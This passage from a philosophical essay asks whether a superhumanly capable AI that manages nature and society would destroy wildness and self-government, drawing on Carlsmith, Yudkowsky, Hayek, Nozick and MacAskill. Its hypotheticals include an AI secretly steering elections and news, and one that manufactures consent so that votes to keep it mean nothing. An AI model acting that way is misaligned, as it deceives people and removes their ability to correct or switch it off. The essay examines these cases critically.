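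Carlsmith thinks something would still be missing, and he tries to identify it by examining his reaction to the idea of casually cutting down an ancient redwood. He doubts that he objects because the forest might yield a vaccine or because other people enjoy the tree. He isn't thinking of the welfare of the animals that depend on it either, and he doesn't believe the tree is conscious. He calls his attitude a kind of *respect*, but admits that he can't explain it clearly and that it may be a confusion.

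This kind of respect need not rule out control. If the system protected the redwood from fire and beetles for a thousand years, someone who objects only to casually cutting trees down would have no complaint.

He also describes a joy in things we do not fully control. Surfing depends on waves the surfer did not make, and love and conversation need another person who can surprise us. This is a better reason to limit the system's control, but like Goodin's argument about a larger setting, it seems to be about what is good for people. A system that served people's welfare would already take this joy into account, and could hide its work if people only needed to *feel* that something was beyond control.

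A further part of green is attachment to what already exists. Carlsmith discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought there was some reason not to replace All Souls College in Oxford, where he taught, even with something better. Cohen's reason applies to valuable things that people built as much as to wild ones. It would count against replacing the Norfolk Broads or a much-loved managed valley, so it can't explain why anyone should prefer an unmanaged valley.

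In a footnote, Carlsmith suggests that people with the outlook he calls "green" may reject the question of what to do with unlimited knowledge and power, because such a situation is so far from the human condition. That distance is a good reason to distrust our reactions to the imagined system. But if someone did build it, rejecting the question would not help anyone decide how to use it.

Carlsmith claims that something can be lost even when a change is worth making. He does not conclude that people should refuse the power to make such changes. He expects that a future with far more control could be much better overall than the present, and thinks the wrong sort of green could lead people badly astray.

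### "Balance" as an excuse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, attacks this outlook in his short story *The Sword of Good* (2009). A wizard warns the hero, Hirou, that the Lord of Dark plans to cast a spell that will destroy the balance of nature and replace it with a single will. When Hirou meets him, the Lord of Dark asks whether "balance" is the wizards' name for a world where some people live in castles while others starve, and where plague follows years of health. He says that wizards use the word "at only and exactly those times that you don't want to bother". Hirou decides that the Lord of Dark is right and helps him cast the spell.

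The speech is effective because the wizards have the power to help and a comfortable reason not to. Anyone who recommends restraint should therefore ask whom it would harm. For example, leaving a river undammed can please hikers while flooding a village where they don't live.

But the story's two options aren't the only ones. The wizards leave the sick to die for the sake of balance, while the Lord of Dark would cure them by taking control of the world. In reality, doctors eradicated smallpox without taking control of the rest of nature. Someone who values wildness can want starvation and plague to end and still question what the Lord of Dark would do with the rivers.

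Carlsmith makes a different criticism. Hirou kills a wizard because the spell needs a sacrifice, without asking why or looking for an alternative. He then lets the Lord of Dark touch a magic sword that kills anyone with bad intentions. The Lord of Dark survives, but Carlsmith points out that good intentions do not make a ruler accountable to anyone. The same criticism would apply to the imagined AI system, since people might object to having no way to correct it even if it never needed correcting.

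### Would the system end nature by arranging the world?

If nature is whatever nobody has arranged, a superhuman optimiser would destroy nature as soon as it began arranging people's surroundings, no matter how many trees and flowers it kept. One reply is that the trees and flowers are what matter, and that it is silly to care about nature apart from them.

A more moderate view is that the arrangement of a forest matters as well as its trees. From the late eighteenth century, German foresters replaced mixed woods with orderly plantations that were easier to measure and harvest. The plantations were less resistant to disease and bad weather, because the untidiness of the mixed woods had helped protect them. This is a reason to manage forests better, and a competent AI system would account for it and could plant a wood as untidy as any wild one.

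Arranging something does not always mean controlling it, and the argument that nature would end everywhere also depends on equating the two. A marine aquarium can hold a mixture of fish, corals and smaller animals so well balanced that its owner supplies only light and electricity. Like the makers of Vogel's wild artefacts, an AI system that restored a coast and then withdrew would leave natural processes free, far more so than in the aquarium. It could also leave some valleys untouched, and its power to interfere would not alone make them less wild.

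The system's foresight creates a harder problem. Suppose it predicts the next thousand years of ten valleys, approves of what will happen in seven, and manages only the other three. It would have intervened in the seven if it had foreseen one of their forests dying, so it lets them follow their own course only because it approves of that course. To leave a valley really wild, the system would have to not intervene, whatever it foresaw, at least within wide limits.

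A ranger who leaves a herd alone does not know which fawns will starve next winter. An AI system that did the same would know and could feed them, so its decision would be much harsher than any ranger's. Ignorance isn't the only argument for restraint, but it makes restraint much easier to accept.

### Three societies

The same questions arise about people. Imagine three societies that have equally good food, health and friendships.

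In the *self-run* society, outcomes result from elections, trade, family arguments and accident. In the *secretly steered* society, an AI system chooses outcomes and brings them about through small adjustments that nobody notices. For example, it delays a train so that two people meet, or moves a news story up the page a week before an election. In the *consenting* society, the system does the same things, but people voted for it after a full explanation and can vote each year to switch it off.

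On some theories of welfare, being deceived makes people worse off in itself. Suppose, then, that the secretly steered society gets slightly longer holidays to make up for this loss of welfare.

| Society | Do people know how outcomes come about? | Do their choices settle the outcomes? | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-run | Roughly | Yes, along with luck | Protection from its own mistakes |
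| Secretly steered | No | No | Truth and self-government |
| Consenting | Yes | Only through the yearly vote | An undirected course, and practice at running things |

The self-run society is easy to romanticise. Its welfare matches that of the others only by assumption in this example, and its voters may start a war next year. A parent whose child died because of her neighbours' foolish decision could reasonably ask why their freedom to make it was worth so much.

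The secretly steered society lacks the most. Its people argue about politics and congratulate themselves on good decisions, but the system would have produced the same results whatever they decided. In his 2009 essay *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky says that a person can want "to really steer my own life, not just believe that I do". The managed valley lacks wildness too, but its management deceives nobody.

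It is less obvious what the consenting society lacks, but its language may be an example. Nobody designed English, which changed as millions of people borrowed words, misheard them and made jokes. An AI system could guide those changes with everyone's approval, without deceiving or coercing anyone. It could keep the language expressive and easy to spell, and children would learn it faster. But the language would no longer grow out of what its speakers said to one another. Some people would call that a loss, while others would welcome the easier spelling.

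### Does it matter how a society got here?

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known case for unplanned social order. In his 1945 article "The Use of Knowledge in Society", he imagines that tin becomes scarce. Its price rises, and thousands of firms use less tin without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it. The price combines facts about particular places and times that no central planner could collect.

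This argument for markets is instrumental. It rests on the claim that markets use knowledge better than planners do, and a planner who already had the knowledge would not need them. Hayek came close to saying this in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), where he wrote that there would be little case for liberty if people were omniscient.

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern gives a different reason to value unplanned processes such as markets and evolution, which is that they can limit the damage from a faster planner whose judgement is biased. They are slow and poor at planning ahead, but they respond to what really works. For example, managers may believe in a bad product for years, but bankruptcy eventually stops them from making it. In practice, this is an excellent reason not to let one system decide everything, but it does not apply to a system that is assumed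 to make hardly any mistakes.

Nozick's argument differs in that it would hold even with perfect knowledge. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argues that the justice of a distribution depends on how it came about. If people acquired their property fairly and exchanged it freely, the result is just, however unequal it is. Two societies with the same distribution of property can therefore differ in justice if one distribution resulted from theft.

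Nozick illustrates this with the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. He starts from whatever distribution the reader thinks is fairest. A million people then each choose to pay Chamberlain 25 cents to watch him play, and he ends up with $250,000 more than he had under that distribution. To preserve the original distribution, somebody would have to forbid the payments or keep taking the money back. Similarly, the climate controller has to keep correcting whatever departs from its targets.

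Like Elliot in his defence of the dunes, Nozick holds that identical things can differ in value if their histories differ, but the two care about different features of history. Nozick cares about whether anyone violated people's rights, so for him a carefully planned result can be just. If a rich woman gives away her fortune according to a detailed scheme, the outcome is as just as if she had scattered it at random. But if a hundred separate burglaries leave one street poor, the result is unjust even though nobody planned it.

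His theory therefore gives a clear objection to the secretly steered society if the system moves people's money without permission, but none to steering that everyone has freely accepted. It also does not apply to a river, which owns nothing anyone could steal. The theory shows that history can matter for reasons other than welfare, but a defender of wild valleys still needs an argument that *undirected* history matters.

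### People can consent and a river cannot

The patient's consent explains most of the moral difference between a surgeon and an attacker who make the same cut. Nothing like consent could morally distinguish two dams on the same river, because a river can't authorise a manager, refuse one, or resent having had no say.

Steering people can therefore wrong them in a way that damming a river can't wrong the river. People can remove this wrong by agreeing to be steered, but agreement can't restore the kind of independence that a managed river has lost. The consenting society shows that the loss of authority and the loss of independence are separate. Its members regain authority over their lives by agreeing, but the outcomes are just as directed as before.

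People's agreement to be managed by the system can matter only if they know what it does, have a real alternative and can change their minds. Even then, if 60% of voters choose to keep the system, it still manages the other 40% and all the children who were too young to vote. Ordinary governments also rule people who didn't choose them, but they leave many areas of life alone, and dissenters can try to win the next election.

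Even that remedy might fail if the system is very capable. A system that can arrange for two people to meet can probably get sixty per cent of people to vote for it. Gabriel notes that people who have had few opportunities may come to want less. A system could produce the same adjustment deliberately by raising a generation that never wished to govern itself, and it would then win every vote without the votes giving it any authority.

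The consenting society therefore needs an area of life that the system does not steer. That area must include at least the debate about whether to keep the system, because steering that debate would undermine the society's consent. People could then hear bad arguments and make a choice that the system had correctly predicted they would regret.

### Setting rules instead of results

Yudkowsky does not think the answer is to give up powerful help. *Free to Optimize* distinguishes two ways help can harm the people who receive it. People may stop trying because they rely on it, as some children with large trust funds do. Help can also remove the connection between what a person chooses and what happens to her.

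Yudkowsky explains the second danger with an example about money. An AI system predicts that you will earn $999,750 by yourself, but its goal is for you to have at least $1,000,000. It gives you $250, and you earn the rest. You seem to have earned 99.975% of the money yourself, but the system would have given you the whole million if it had predicted that you would do nothing.

Now compare a system that gives everyone $1,000,000 and then leaves them alone:

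| What you would earn by yourself | Your total if the system tops you up to $1,000,000 | Your total if it gives you $1,000,000 outright |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $400,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,400,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The outright gift is 4,000 times as large as the $250, but it interferes less because every dollar you earn still adds a dollar to your total. When a system tops you up, your work doesn't change how much you end up with.

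Suppose instead that a system gives you $1,000,000 because it wants you to finish with exactly $1,999,750. You receive the same amount and end with the same total as with the outright gift, but Yudkowsky thinks this gift constrains you more. This is puzzling because it seems to make the value of your freedom depend on how the system reached its decision. A reader commenting on *Free to Optimize* offers a simpler explanation, that your freedom depends on what the system would have done if you had worked more or less. Similarly, the wildness of a valley depends on what its manager would do if the forest began to shrink.

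Yudkowsky proposes that a powerful system should improve the background rules and leave the results to people. He compares this with judges, who follow precedent rather than seek the best outcome in every case, because people need predictable law to plan. Gravity also works the same way for everyone, so people can learn to use it rather than pray for exceptions. *31 Laws of Fun*, his later summary of these ideas, recommends "a good initial choice of rules" over any pressure on individual lives.

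Commenters on the original essay doubted that the rules could be simple enough. Rules that made the world kinder might be so complicated that applying them would take intelligence, so people would again be living under an alien mind. Yudkowsky himself complains that no one can know all the regulations in a modern legal system.

A rule can be simple, stable and the same for everyone and still remove people's control. Two examples are "Top everyone up to $1,000,000" and the climate controller's instruction to cool the planet when it is too warm. The background rules must therefore, like gravity, have no target result for the people or places they govern.

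The other problem is that if the system can predict what everyone will do under each possible set of laws, it can choose the results by choosing the laws. For example, it might compare a million tax codes and pick the one under which Ann marries Ben. To avoid this, it would have to judge rules by general features, such as whether they prevent famine, and ignore their effects on particular people.

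The proposal would also harm some people. Under fixed rules, somebody will make a series of bad choices and end up destitute without the system intervening. An income floor would reduce the harm. If the system topped up only people who would otherwise have less than $20,000, a person who could earn $15,000 would gain nothing by earning it, but choices would still have their full effect for everyone above the floor. Climate operators who corrected only large departures would similarly leave smaller variations alone.

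A system could apply the same idea to nature by changing the rules once and then withdrawing. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses parasites whose larvae eat their way out of living animals. It asks whether people with advanced technology should preserve these parasites unchanged, when they could instead give the larvae an anaesthetic or make the adults lay their eggs in plants. Like Johannsen's gene drives, such a change would reduce a valley's naturalness much more than its wildness.

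The supplement then applies the example to humans, suggesting that an AI with mixed feelings about us might edit out our loneliness or our music. Its main concern is an AI whose values differ from ours, but a system that served welfare might also remove loneliness. If it made the change once and then stopped intervening, it would have set a rule rather than an outcome, yet most people would still want to be asked first. The proposal limits how a system interferes once the rules are in place, but people also need a say in choosing those rules.

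### How much worse would such a future be?

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that people who want to improve the long-term future should aim for more than survival. In his series of essays, published by the research organisation Forethought, he suggests that a future most people would call a utopia might still fall far short of the best possible one. Tremlett (2026), in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, invited members of an online forum to debate the series in April 2026.

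One reason it considers, in the full *Better Futures* series, is that the value of a future may be the *product* of several factors and not their sum. Suppose, as an illustration, that a future scores 0.9 out of 1 for welfare, freedom and knowledge but only 0.1 for wildness. The average is 0.7, which is fairly good. The product is much lower:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.07

If values multiply in this way, a mostly managed future would be only about 7% as good as the best one. But it is hard to believe that wildness works like this, because a future without any would then be worth nothing, and a happy community on a space station, where nothing is wild, is surely worth something. It is more plausible that wildness adds to a good future than that every good future needs it.

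According to a reader's *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill also thinks that people who do not know what the best future is should aim for *viatopia*, a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. This favours keeping society self-run for now. But in this argument, as in Hayek's case for markets, self-direction is valuable as a way of finding something better, which gives no obvious reason to continue it once people have found that.

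In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what people would do in a "solved world", where technology can do everything people do, and do it better, so nobody needs to work, study or even choose their own curtains. People could still set themselves challenges, as golfers do by using clubs to get the ball to the hole instead of carrying it there. People would also need to make their own effort to achieve some aims. For example, a daughter who has promised to tend her mother's grave would not keep that promise by sending a machine.

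Wild places could survive in a solved world for similar reasons. People might leave a river alone because they enjoyed not knowing where it would run, or because they had promised their grandparents. The river would be just as wild whatever their reason, as long as nobody corrected its course. But the reason could affect how long it stayed wild, since people who left it alone for their own enjoyment might dam it when they got bored.
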